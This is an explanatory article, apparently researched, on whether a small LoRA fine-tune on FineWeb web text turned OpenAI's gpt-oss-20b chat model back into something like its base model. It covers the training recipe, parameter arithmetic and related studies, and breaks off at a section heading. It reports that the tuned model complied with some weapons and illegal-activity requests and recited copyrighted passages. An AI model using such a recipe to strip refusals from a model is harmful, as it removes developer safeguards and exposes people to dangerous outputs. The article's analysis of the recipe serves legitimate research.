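# Can a small LoRA fine-tune on ordinary web text make a safety-tuned chat model behave like its base model?

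## Base models, chat models and low-rank fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue documents from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further to answer users as an assistant and refuse some of their requests. This produces a chat model, like those behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers the network computes with, so that anyone can run the models or train them further.

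In August 2025 the researcher Jack Morris trained a small add-on to one such chat model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on ordinary web pages and reported that the model again behaved like a base model. Evaluating his claim requires some background, because "like a base model" can mean several things and the comparison doesn't include the original gpt-oss base model.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, each typically a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

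Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next in a document gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over the T tokens of the text:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01. The loss depends only on this probability, not on whether the text is true or useful. On a page that records a quarrel, for example, the model lowers its loss by predicting that the quarrel will continue.

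A base model given only the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Spain?", because one question often follows another in forums and collections of test questions. A chat model replies that the capital of France is Paris. Ewerlof uses the same prompt in *Base models vs instruct models* to show a base model continuing with further questions, and course pages from the University of New Mexico describe a base model extending a list of quiz questions.

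The base model has learned that Paris is the capital of France. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes that a base model may well produce "Paris" after a prompt ending in "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", because that layout is common in its training text and the answer is the most likely continuation. Base models less reliably follow requests with several constraints at once, such as a request for a single-field JSON object with an exact key and no surrounding text. So base and chat models differ partly in what they do by default, and the layout of a test prompt can make one look like the other.

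### What post-training adds

Post-training usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers, using the same loss as in pretraining but typically counting only the answers' tokens. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

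Post-training differs considerably between models, so undoing it means something different for each one. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes in open models, examines models trained in several ways. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For Apertus 1.5 8B, the developers put reinforcement learning before preference optimization and added a final alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 7B was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no supervised stage.

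OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning similar to that used for its o3 model, on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. This taught the model to write a chain of thought, or step-by-step working, before its answer, and to call tools such as a web browser and a Python interpreter. On AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 chain-of-thought tokens per problem. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and on the 2025 AIME without tools, gpt-oss-20b scores 37.1% at low effort and 91.7% at high. A fine-tune that removed the habit of working through problems could therefore greatly reduce the model's mathematics scores, even if its knowledge were unchanged.

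OpenAI trained the model to refuse using what it calls deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The aims were to have the model decline a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice, and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Earlier, OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Even a perfect return to the base model would therefore produce a model that had been trained on less of that material than an unfiltered crawl contains.

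Post-training also gave the model a persona. OpenAI attributes gpt-oss's ChatGPT-like personality to similar reinforcement learning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares the internals of different models, finds a feature (roughly, a direction in the network's internal activity) tied to the persona's identity. Amplifying this feature made gpt-oss-20b identify itself as "ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI".

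### The chat template

Chat models receive messages inside a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. OpenAI's template for gpt-oss is called harmony. It has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and when instructions conflict, those from the role earlier in that order take precedence. It also sorts the assistant's output into separate channels for the chain of thought, tool calls and the answer that the user sees.

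When a user types the France question into a chat program, the program puts it in a template: a system message that includes the reasoning level, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text. It is still predicting the next token, but post-training has made it likely to continue text in this layout with some brief reasoning and then "Paris".

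OpenAI describes correct use of the chat format as critical to getting the models' best performance. Ordinary web pages lack the format's markers, so training on them never exercises the model in the format where it learned to be an assistant. The same model may also look quite different depending on whether a test uses the format.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory and has since become standard.

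Most of a network's weights sit in matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns an input vector x of length k into an output vector of length d. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks the rank r, which is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction, and Hu and colleagues note that tuning it is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, the size of each training step. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero. The adapted model is therefore identical to the original at first and changes only as it trains on the text.

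In a rank-one adapter, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. Before scaling, the correction adds b times the number a·x to the output, so it is always a multiple of one fixed vector, and the multiple depends only on the input's component along one direction. Rank 16 allows sixteen such input directions and sixteen such output vectors. The rank limits how many directions the change can use but not its size along each one, so a small adapter can still alter behaviour drastically if the behaviour depends on a few directions.

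Training a d × k weight matrix W directly means training d × k numbers, while a rank-r adapter has r(d + k). The layers of gpt-oss-20b pass along vectors of 2,880 numbers. A square matrix of that width holds 2,880 × 2,880 = 8,294,400 weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 16 × (2,880 + 2,880) = 92,160, or 1.1% as many. A rank-1 adapter holds 5,760, and at rank 1,440 the adapter has as many numbers as the matrix. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b contains 32 parallel feed-forward sub-networks, called experts, of which four process any given token. The experts account for about 19.1 of the model's 20.9 billion parameters.

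Hu and colleagues found that LoRA at rank one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, such as turning questions into database queries, even though the full rank of the weight matrices was 12,288. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker results on harder tasks. After the base model Llama-2-7B was trained on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the problems in a programming benchmark, and LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4%. LoRA did better on general language and common-sense questions, which the training did not cover, averaging 61.7% against 54.5% for full fine-tuning. With question-and-answer data instead of raw code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning. The paper also found that full fine-tuning makes changes of much higher rank than typical adapters can express, so a small adapter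 might be unable to cancel post-training.

Biderman and colleagues started from a base model, so LoRA preserved the base model's abilities. If the starting point is a chat model, LoRA should similarly preserve its chat behavior. Their mildest case of forgetting also supports this, since it came from training on mathematical web pages made up largely of English sentences, the closest thing in their study to general web text. The effect on chat behavior could still be large, because that behavior may be more fragile than a model's grasp of common sense. But these results still mean that low-rank training on web text is mild by the usual standards of fine-tuning, and that a report of it completely reversing chat training needs good evidence.

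When training ends, the user can add the correction to W and save the sum. The merged model has the same size and shape as the original and runs at the same speed. Anyone who kept the adapter can subtract it later.

### FineWeb

The web pages in Morris's experiment came from FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the company Hugging Face describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they built it from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2007. They extracted the main text of each page, dropped sites on a blocklist of adult content, kept pages that a classifier scored as English, and removed repetitive or low-quality text. That left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced the total to 20 trillion, and further quality filters reduced it to 15 trillion. To choose among filters,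 the team trained more than 70 small models on different versions of the data and compared their benchmark scores.

"Generic web text" in this sense is fairly clean, and its makers selected it for how well models learn from it. They did not deliberately include instructions paired with answers, or harmful examples. It is also a different dataset from the one used to train gpt-oss, which OpenAI has kept private and describes as text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

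### What "like the base model" can mean

The strictest meaning is that the tuned model has the same weights as the base model. Morris does not claim this. He says in VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) that he "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error". An adapter on a few matrices doesn't change the others, so it could restore the original weights only if post-training had changed nothing outside those few. Most purposes don't require equal weights anyway, because two networks with different weights can compute the same thing. For example, reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output.

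Morris's wording points to a looser meaning, the same probabilities over text. The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With P for the base model's probabilities and Q for the tuned model's, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. It grows large when the tuned model gives almost no probability to something that the base model does often. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so a reported figure means little without its direction. Researchers compute it at many positions in many texts and take the average.

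A third meaning is the same behaviour on chosen tests, such as how often a model refuses or answers a question directly. For any one test, the share of the gap closed puts the result on a common scale:

share = (chat score − tuned score) / (chat score − base score)

A share of 0 means the tuned model still scores like the chat model, and a share of 1 means it scores like the base model.

An invented example shows both measures at work. Suppose that three models receive the bare France question many times, and that what comes next falls into three kinds with these probabilities:

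| What follows the question | Chat model | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Another question | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

How much closer fine-tuning brings the chat model to the base model depends on the measure. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.20 ln(0.20/0.40) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10), or about 0.10. The same sum for the chat model is 1.62, so fine-tuning removed about 94% of the divergence. For the rate of direct answers, it closed (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 71%, of the gap. The tuned model still answers directly twice as often as the base model.

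A model's expected loss on a body of text equals a constant, set by how unpredictable the text is, plus the KL divergence of the model from the distribution that the text came from. Training on FineWeb therefore pulls a model toward FineWeb's distribution. It pulls the model toward OpenAI's base model only to the extent that the base model's predictions match that distribution.

The share of the gap closed is unstable when the chat and base scores are close together, and it can exceed 1 if the tuned model overshoots the base score. It also doesn't show how a model reached its score. For example, besides the identity feature, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but coherence fell sharply and the model mostly invented passages instead of reciting the real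 ones. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded a complete change, even though a test of recitation would have found little recovered.

Both measures need the true base model, which supplies P in the KL divergence and the base score in the share. OpenAI has not released the base model for gpt-oss. When gpt-oss launched, Turing Post (2025) noted that OpenAI had published only the final, safety-trained versions, and called the missing base models a significant limitation for research. Another developer's base model is a poor substitute because, besides lacking post-training, it differs from gpt-oss in data, size and design. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) faces the same problem with commercial models that have no public base version, because it cannot separate the effect of post-training from the identity of the model. It therefore used Llama 3.1 and OLMo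 2, whose base models and checkpoints after each later stage are all public.

Outsiders can measure the scores of gpt-oss-20b and a fine-tuned version of it, but they can only guess the base model's score because the base model isn't public. Measuring how far a fine-tune moves a chat model back toward its base therefore requires a model family whose base model anyone can download.

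## The experiment on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released the gpt-oss chat models on August 5, 2025, without a base model. Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, tried to recover one from the smaller chat model by training it further on web pages. He published the result, gpt-oss-20b-base, within two weeks of OpenAI's release.

### Ten million samples without a prompt

Morris started with what gpt-oss-20b writes without a prompt. To sample a model this way, a program typically supplies only the token that marks the start of a text and lets the model continue. The probability of generating a particular document is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, and pretraining fits those probabilities to real documents. Over many runs, a base model should therefore produce a roughly representative sample of its training data.

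Morris drew 10 million samples from gpt-oss-20b, and almost none resembled web text, so post-training had changed more than how the model replies to users. But OpenAI's pretraining data leaned toward science and code, so the original base model may have produced fewer ordinary web pages than a model trained on FineWeb would. That probably can't explain why almost none of the samples resembled web text, though nobody outside OpenAI can check what the base model produced.

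The samples also don't show what the model does when a user supplies the first lines of a web page. A good enough prompt might produce base-like text without any training. According to VentureBeat, Morris tried clever prompting in his early experiments and found it ineffective, but the article doesn't describe the prompts.

### The training run

Morris changed course after talking to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who was by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. Morris came to see reversing alignment as a small optimization problem. If most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a tiny low-rank update might be enough to restore free text generation. LoRA is a suitable way to test this hypothesis because it can make only low-rank changes. If it works, a low-rank change is enough, at least for the behaviour tested.

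Morris trained the model on about 20,000 FineWeb documents. He kept their format as close to pretraining as he could, with a start-of-text token and no chat template, so that the model would learn nothing new and only resume writing general text.

Morris gives the rest of the recipe in the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base* on Hugging Face. The adapter had rank 16 and covered "the MLP layers at layers 7, 15, and 23". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward part of a layer, which in gpt-oss consists of 32 experts. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0, so these are the last layers of its first, middle and final thirds. He chose so few to keep the rank of the change as low as possible. By his count, the adapter had 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model. Training ran for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 16, a maximum sequence length of 8,192 tokens and a learning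 rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. He told VentureBeat that it took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors. He then merged the adapter into the model's weights.

### How small the run was

At 16 sequences per step, 1,500 steps come to 24,000 sequences. If every sequence had been full, the model would have seen 24,000 × 8,192 tokens, or about 197 million. The true total was probably far lower, because few web pages are that long. At an average of 1,000 tokens per sequence, it would have been 24 million. There were also more sequences than documents, which numbered about 20,000, so Morris may have used some documents twice or split long ones. His training program also skipped batches that risked overloading the processors' memory, which could explain part of the difference.

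Even the upper estimate of Morris's training data is tiny compared with the data used in pretraining. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, puts FineWeb at 18.5 trillion tokens, up from 15 trillion in the original release. Morris used at most one in 94,000 of those 18.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI says only that it trained gpt-oss on "trillions of tokens". If that means at least two trillion, his run added no more than 0.01% to the model's training data.

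The run looks larger when measured in computing time. Eight processors running for four days make 8 × 96 = 768 GPU-hours. OpenAI needed 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b, so somewhat more than 210,000. Morris's run used about 0.4% as many, on chips of similar speed, but it used them inefficiently. Even at the ceiling of 197 million tokens, each processor handled only 71 tokens per second. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter. With 3.6 billion active parameters, that comes to about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single H200 at 40% of its peak speed would finish in roughly three hours. Morris told VentureBeat that the Hugging Face software he used crashed often and supported only some ways of training a model with experts.

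The learning rate was also low, at 2 × 10⁻⁶. A tutorial by the YouTuber Fahd Mirza, summarized in digifella's *Fahd Mirza* (2026), uses a rate a hundred times higher to fine-tune the same model with LoRA. Morris doesn't name his optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes. If it was Adam, the usual choice, each step would have changed each trained number by roughly the learning rate at most. The entries of the matrix B start at zero, so after 1,500 steps they would have been no larger than about 0.003. How much this changes the model's weights also depends on the scaling constant α, which the card doesn't list.

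The run wasn't especially small by other standards. Mirza's tutorial uses 163 examples to teach the model a new persona, and Morris used about 150 times as many sequences. An adapter with 60 million parameters is about half the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. It can store much more than an instruction to stop behaving like an assistant, so the small fraction of parameters isn't proof that the adapter only uncovered what was already in the model.

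### The parameter count doesn't match the description

Anyone can check the reported parameter count against the model's dimensions, since a rank-r adapter has r(d + k) parameters per matrix. The vectors passed between layers have 2,880 numbers, and the specifications listed by ApX give the same width for the inside of an expert. Each expert has two weight matrices in the usual software. One takes 2,880 inputs to 5,760 outputs, because it combines two matrices of the same size, and the other takes 2,880 inputs back to 2,880 outputs. An adapter for both has

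r(2,880 + 5,760) + r(2,880 + 2,880) = 14,400r

parameters. With 32 experts in each of three layers, the total is 1,382,400r. At rank 16 that makes 22,118,400, little more than a third of the reported 60,162,048. Nor does any other whole-number rank on those matrices give the reported figure.

The missing parameters could come from attention, the part of each layer that lets the model draw on earlier tokens. OpenAI gives gpt-oss-20b 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, each of dimension 64. The query matrix therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 outputs, and the key and value matrices have 8 × 64 = 512 each. A fourth matrix turns 4,096 numbers back into 2,880. An adapter for all four has

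2r(2,880 + 4,096) + 2r(2,880 + 512) = 20,736r

parameters per layer, or 497,664r across 24 layers. The possible totals are then:

| Matrices adapted | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in layers 7, 15 and 23 | 11,059,200 | 22,118,400 | 44,236,800 |
| Attention in all 24 layers | 3,981,312 | 7,962,624 | 15,925,248 |
| Both | 15,040,512 | 30,081,024 | 60,162,048 |

Rank 32 on both sets of matrices gives exactly the reported number. That Morris used this setup is an inference from the arithmetic, as he hasn't described his adapter that way. The same calculation for Mirza's rank 8 adapter gives 15,040,512 trainable parameters, which is 0.0719% of the model with its adapter and matches the percentage Mirza reported.

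The card's figure of 60,162,048 must be a count of parameters. The card gives the original model's parameter count as 20,974,919,232, but the weights and biases in the architecture add up to 20,914,757,184. The difference is exactly 60,162,048, so the card's total already includes the adapter. This rules out a slip in units, in which the figure would be the size in bytes of a rank-16 adapter on both sets (30,081,024 parameters at two bytes each). Two rank-16 adapters trained on the same matrices would also fit, although their sum could again reach rank 32.

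The usual software makes it easy to adapt attention unintentionally. When the developer hiyouga (2025) added gpt-oss to a fine-tuning tool, Benjamin Bossan pointed out in the discussion that the standard setting reaches only ordinary linear layers and that the experts need a second setting. He referred to an example in OpenAI's cookbook. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* page lists a cookbook guide called "Fine-tuning with gpt-oss and Hugging Face Transformers". The script on Hugging Face's *train gpt oss* page, whose comments cite a tutorial, uses both settings. The first, "all-linear", includes attention throughout the model, and the second lists expert matrices, starting with layers 7 and 15. Another gpt-oss adapter, hosted by FriendliAI, covers the attention matrices and the experts in layers 7, 15 and 23, the same three layers as Morris's. He may well have started from the same recipe and described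 only the second setting.

That would account for the attention parameters but not for the rank. The card for Hugging Face's *Bernard*, an adapter that gives gpt-oss-20b a boisterous comic persona, lists the same total of 60,162,048 parameters. Its developers say they targeted only attention at rank 64, yet also found adapter weights for the experts in three layers. Rank 64 on both the attention and expert weights would give twice that total, but rank 32, which they had also tried, would match it. The figure may come from that earlier run, so it is only weak evidence that this total arises in practice from rank 32 on both.

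Morris's code would show whether he adapted attention, but neither his model card nor the VentureBeat article includes it. Another way to check is to compare the attention matrices in his merged model with OpenAI's, which should differ in many of the 24 layers if he adapted attention and be identical if he didn't.

The adapter is small either way, at 0.11% of the model for rank 16 on the experts alone and 0.29% for the larger configuration. The answer wouldn't affect the samples Morris published, but it would affect what the experiment shows about where chat behaviour sits in the network. If his description is right, changing the feed-forward parts of three layers was enough. On the other reading, he also changed how every layer uses the preceding text, which might be where a model detects whether it is in a conversation. The choice of matrices matters in LoRA generally. Hugging Face's *TRL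 documentation* advises adapting all of them, because an adapter on attention alone does worse even when a higher rank gives it as many parameters. Until someone compares the weights, the experiment is poor evidence that three layers suffice.

### What the tuned model wrote

The card shows one continuation for each of nine short prompts, all without the chat template. After "What is the capital of France?" the model wrote a question about who the president of Peru was, then more quiz questions, as a base model usually would. When asked its name, it answered as Tiffani, a 19-year-old who loves to sing. It followed a question about its favourite coding language with a request for comments and then an advertisement for web design. Given "google.com/", it produced a string of advertising and tracking codes. It continued Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" almost correctly for three lines, then invented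 the rest.

None of the nine continuations contains the step-by-step reasoning that gpt-oss normally writes before an answer. Morris's announcement said the model "doesn't engage in CoT (chain of thought) anymore". The continuations differ markedly from his 10 million samples from the original model, and the comparison is convincing for the layout and subject matter of bare text. It would be more convincing if he had given the original model the same nine prompts in the same bare format. Nine samples are also too few to show how often the tuned model reverts to reasoning.

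Morris also tried some requests that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse. The tuned model complied with some of them, including requests about weapons and illegal activities, according to VentureBeat. The trials were informal, and no one reported a success rate or a check of whether the answers were accurate. Accuracy matters here because a model that merely continues text can produce plausible but wrong instructions.

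The model also reproduced passages word for word from three of the six books that Morris tried. Of all his results, this is the hardest to attribute to the FineWeb training, because a sample of 20,000 web pages is unlikely to have contained those passages. The model had almost certainly memorized them during OpenAI's training, and the fine-tune left at least some of that material intact and made it easy to extract. However, the original model holds the same material, and Morris doesn't report how often it would have continued the same excerpts from bare text. With only six books, the result is also statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

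### What was left of the assistant

When Morris formatted a prompt as a conversation with the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", the fine-tuned model sometimes still answered like a polite chatbot. These labels are ordinary text, not the special tokens of OpenAI's template, so the behaviour can appear without the template. It may be left over from post-training, but the true base model might also have continued such a prompt politely. The model's knowledge extends to June 2024, and by then the web contained many chatbot transcripts.

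The model's behavior inside the chat template is clearer evidence. Morris warns on the model card that the model "will not function as a base model" there. It still seemed to work for its original purpose, and VentureBeat adds that it could still reason through tasks, with some loss of quality. There is no reason to expect a base model that had never seen OpenAI's special tokens to respond to them with orderly reasoning, so at least part of what the model learned in post-training was still in the weights and came back when the template was used.

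This residue is hard to reconcile with Morris's boldest description of the work, his announcement that "we basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training". Commenters on Hacker News objected that he had made a fine-tune and had not extracted a base model. When questioned on X, he made the narrower claim that he had recovered only the base model's distribution "with some error". That may be roughly right on bare text, but it is wrong inside the chat template, where by his own account the model still behaves like the chat model. The claim therefore needs to specify the kind of text as well as the size of the error, and Morris gave no figure for the error.

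### What nobody measured

An exact figure would require the original base model. Without it, Morris could still have measured the loss on held-out FineWeb pages before and after the fine-tune. He could also have repeated his starting experiment on the tuned model, drawing unprompted samples and counting how many resemble web text. The card includes neither result. Because he saved the model often during training, he could also have tested whether the change came in the first hundred steps or built up over all 1,500. A sudden early change would suggest that the adapter was switching between things the model could already do, while a gradual one would look more like learning.

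The card also doesn't give refusal rates, with or without the chat template, or scores on tests of toxicity, truthfulness or mathematics. Morris expected performance under the template to be "somewhat degraded across the board" but didn't say by how much. He reports only one configuration, so we can't tell whether rank 1 would have worked or whether the choice of layers mattered.

Later work has done little to fill these gaps. The only published scores appear to be those on CodeSOTA's *gpt-oss-20b-base* page, which come from a Polish-language leaderboard. The model averages 48.9%, with 85.6% on Belebele, a reading test with four choices per question, and 26.4% on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. FineWeb consists of English pages, so the model's grasp of Polish must come from OpenAI's training, and the fine-tune evidently didn't destroy it. The page has no scores for the original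 gpt-oss-20b and no test of refusals, so it can't show whether the fine-tune improved or damaged the model's Polish, let alone whether it brought the model closer to its base.

Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to continue with non-reasoning chat models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba has published base versions of many Qwen models, so he could have compared a tuned model with the actual base model. He does not seem to have published results from such a comparison.

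## The view that post-training is a thin layer over an intact base model

VentureBeat reported Morris's idea that reversing alignment is a small optimization problem. The idea rests on the view that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and skills from pretraining, and that post-training leaves them in place. Post-training, on this view, mainly selects a style, making an assistant's answers the default among all the kinds of text the model can write. Selecting a style takes only a small change to the model, so selecting the old one again should be just as easy.

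Simple arithmetic supports the last premise. If post-training changed a weight matrix W to W + Δ, adding −Δ restores W exactly, and −Δ has the same size and rank as Δ. So if post-training made only low-rank changes, a low-rank adapter on the same matrices could reverse them completely.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in the opposite direction, which turned base models into assistants. Much of it also predates reasoning models like gpt-oss.

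### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

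"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and as good or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

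A thousand examples can't teach a model much about the world, so LIMA's knowledge must have come from pretraining. This is good evidence for the first premise. It also suggests that Morris's 20,000 web pages are plenty of data to change a model's style.

But LIMA shows only how little post-training can be enough for a decent assistant, and companies may do much more. The difference is clearest in safety, where only 13 of LIMA's training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. OpenAI trained gpt-oss much more heavily to refuse, so LIMA can't show that gpt-oss's refusals are an equally thin layer.

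### Where the chat model departs from the base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared chat models with their base models. They had a chat model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. Then, at each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

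Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. They called the remaining positions shifted, and these made up less than 8% in each of the three pairs of models they examined. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words such as "However" and "Here", along with refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models usually agreed on the tokens that stated facts. In one example, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua", the key word of the answer, and the dog's weight and length.

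The KL divergence between the two models was highest at the start of an answer and fell as the answer went on. This may help explain why almost none of Morris's 10 million unprompted samples from gpt-oss-20b looked like web text. With no prompt, the first few tokens determine what kind of document follows. A change confined mostly to those tokens could prevent nearly every sample from looking like web text, even if the model could still write it.

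*Nudging* (2024) applies the same comparison to Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B. The base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. This fits the idea that post-training selects a style, since a reply can open in many plausible ways and post-training makes some of them more likely.

Lin and colleagues also tried to turn base models into assistants without further training, by putting a system prompt and three fixed examples of well-styled answers in front of each question. With this prompt, base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the official chat versions on a test of 1,000 instructions.

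The agreement figures make the models look more alike than they are in use, because the chat model wrote the context at every position. A base model that sees an answer beginning "Thank you for asking!" will probably continue it as an answer, but it might not have started one on its own. Differences also accumulate over the length of an answer. If the models agreed independently at 77.7% of positions, the base model would reproduce a 20-token answer exactly about 0.6% of the time (0.777²⁰).

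The comparison also used chat answers, while Morris's claim is about web text. Lin and colleagues didn't measure how much a chat model's predictions on ordinary web pages differ from its base model's. That measurement would be more relevant here, and anyone could make it for models with public base versions, such as Llama 2.

### Instruction following from poems

Even if post-training shifts only a few tokens, the change may not be simple. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a chess analogy. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. The researchers then tested how simple the change from base model to assistant could be.

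They fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on one narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title, and then gave it general requests. A language model judged the answers against those of another copy of Llama-2-7B trained on the LIMA examples. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

| What Llama-2-7B trained on | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
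| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% |
| LIMA answers without the questions | 43.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poems, but its results table lists that figure for mathematics problems. Whichever is correct, a model fine-tuned only on 571 poems could answer a request for a recipe with a recipe. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered almost everything with chess moves. Results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining. Its win rate rose from 4.7% to 21.9% after training on poems.

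Hewitt and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions without any training. They multiplied its probabilities by those from three handwritten rules, which gradually made the answer more likely to end, penalized repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of head-to-head comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of the same model.

The base model could already match answers to requests well. It gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to a different request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. It rarely wrote such answers because other kinds of text were even more probable.

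This is the best evidence that a small change can turn a base model into an assistant, but it is weaker evidence that a small change can turn the assistant back into a base model. If many different changes lead to instruction following, the behaviour may be easy to produce and hard to remove. Hewitt and colleagues remark that changing a model's behaviour in general may be surprisingly hard, because models so readily follow instructions outside the data they were tuned on.

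### Web text without any fine-tuning

Base-model behaviour that survives in a chat model would be better evidence for Morris's direction. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, only the token that marks the start of a text. The first three samples opened like the title of a clinical trial, an essay on the origins of Cinderella and a Python program. They wanted a substitute for Meta's private pretraining data for an experiment on forgetting, and found that samples generated this way worked well.

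Supervised fine-tuning typically computes the loss only on the answer tokens, so it never directly trains what the model writes after a bare start token. The base model's behaviour in that case could survive just because no training changed it.

Morris found almost the opposite in gpt-oss-20b. The models differ in size, developer and pretraining data, and gpt-oss had heavy reinforcement learning for reasoning, so it's hard to say which difference explains the results. The evidence is also uneven, because Marek and colleagues show only three openings, don't report how many of their samples resembled pretraining text, and don't compare those samples with any from the Llama base model.

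Still, the Llama result shows that base-like text doesn't always mean fine-tuning has reversed post-training. Anyone repeating Morris's experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would need to sample the model before fine-tuning it, since it might already write web pages.

### Why the adapter can't be subtracting post-training

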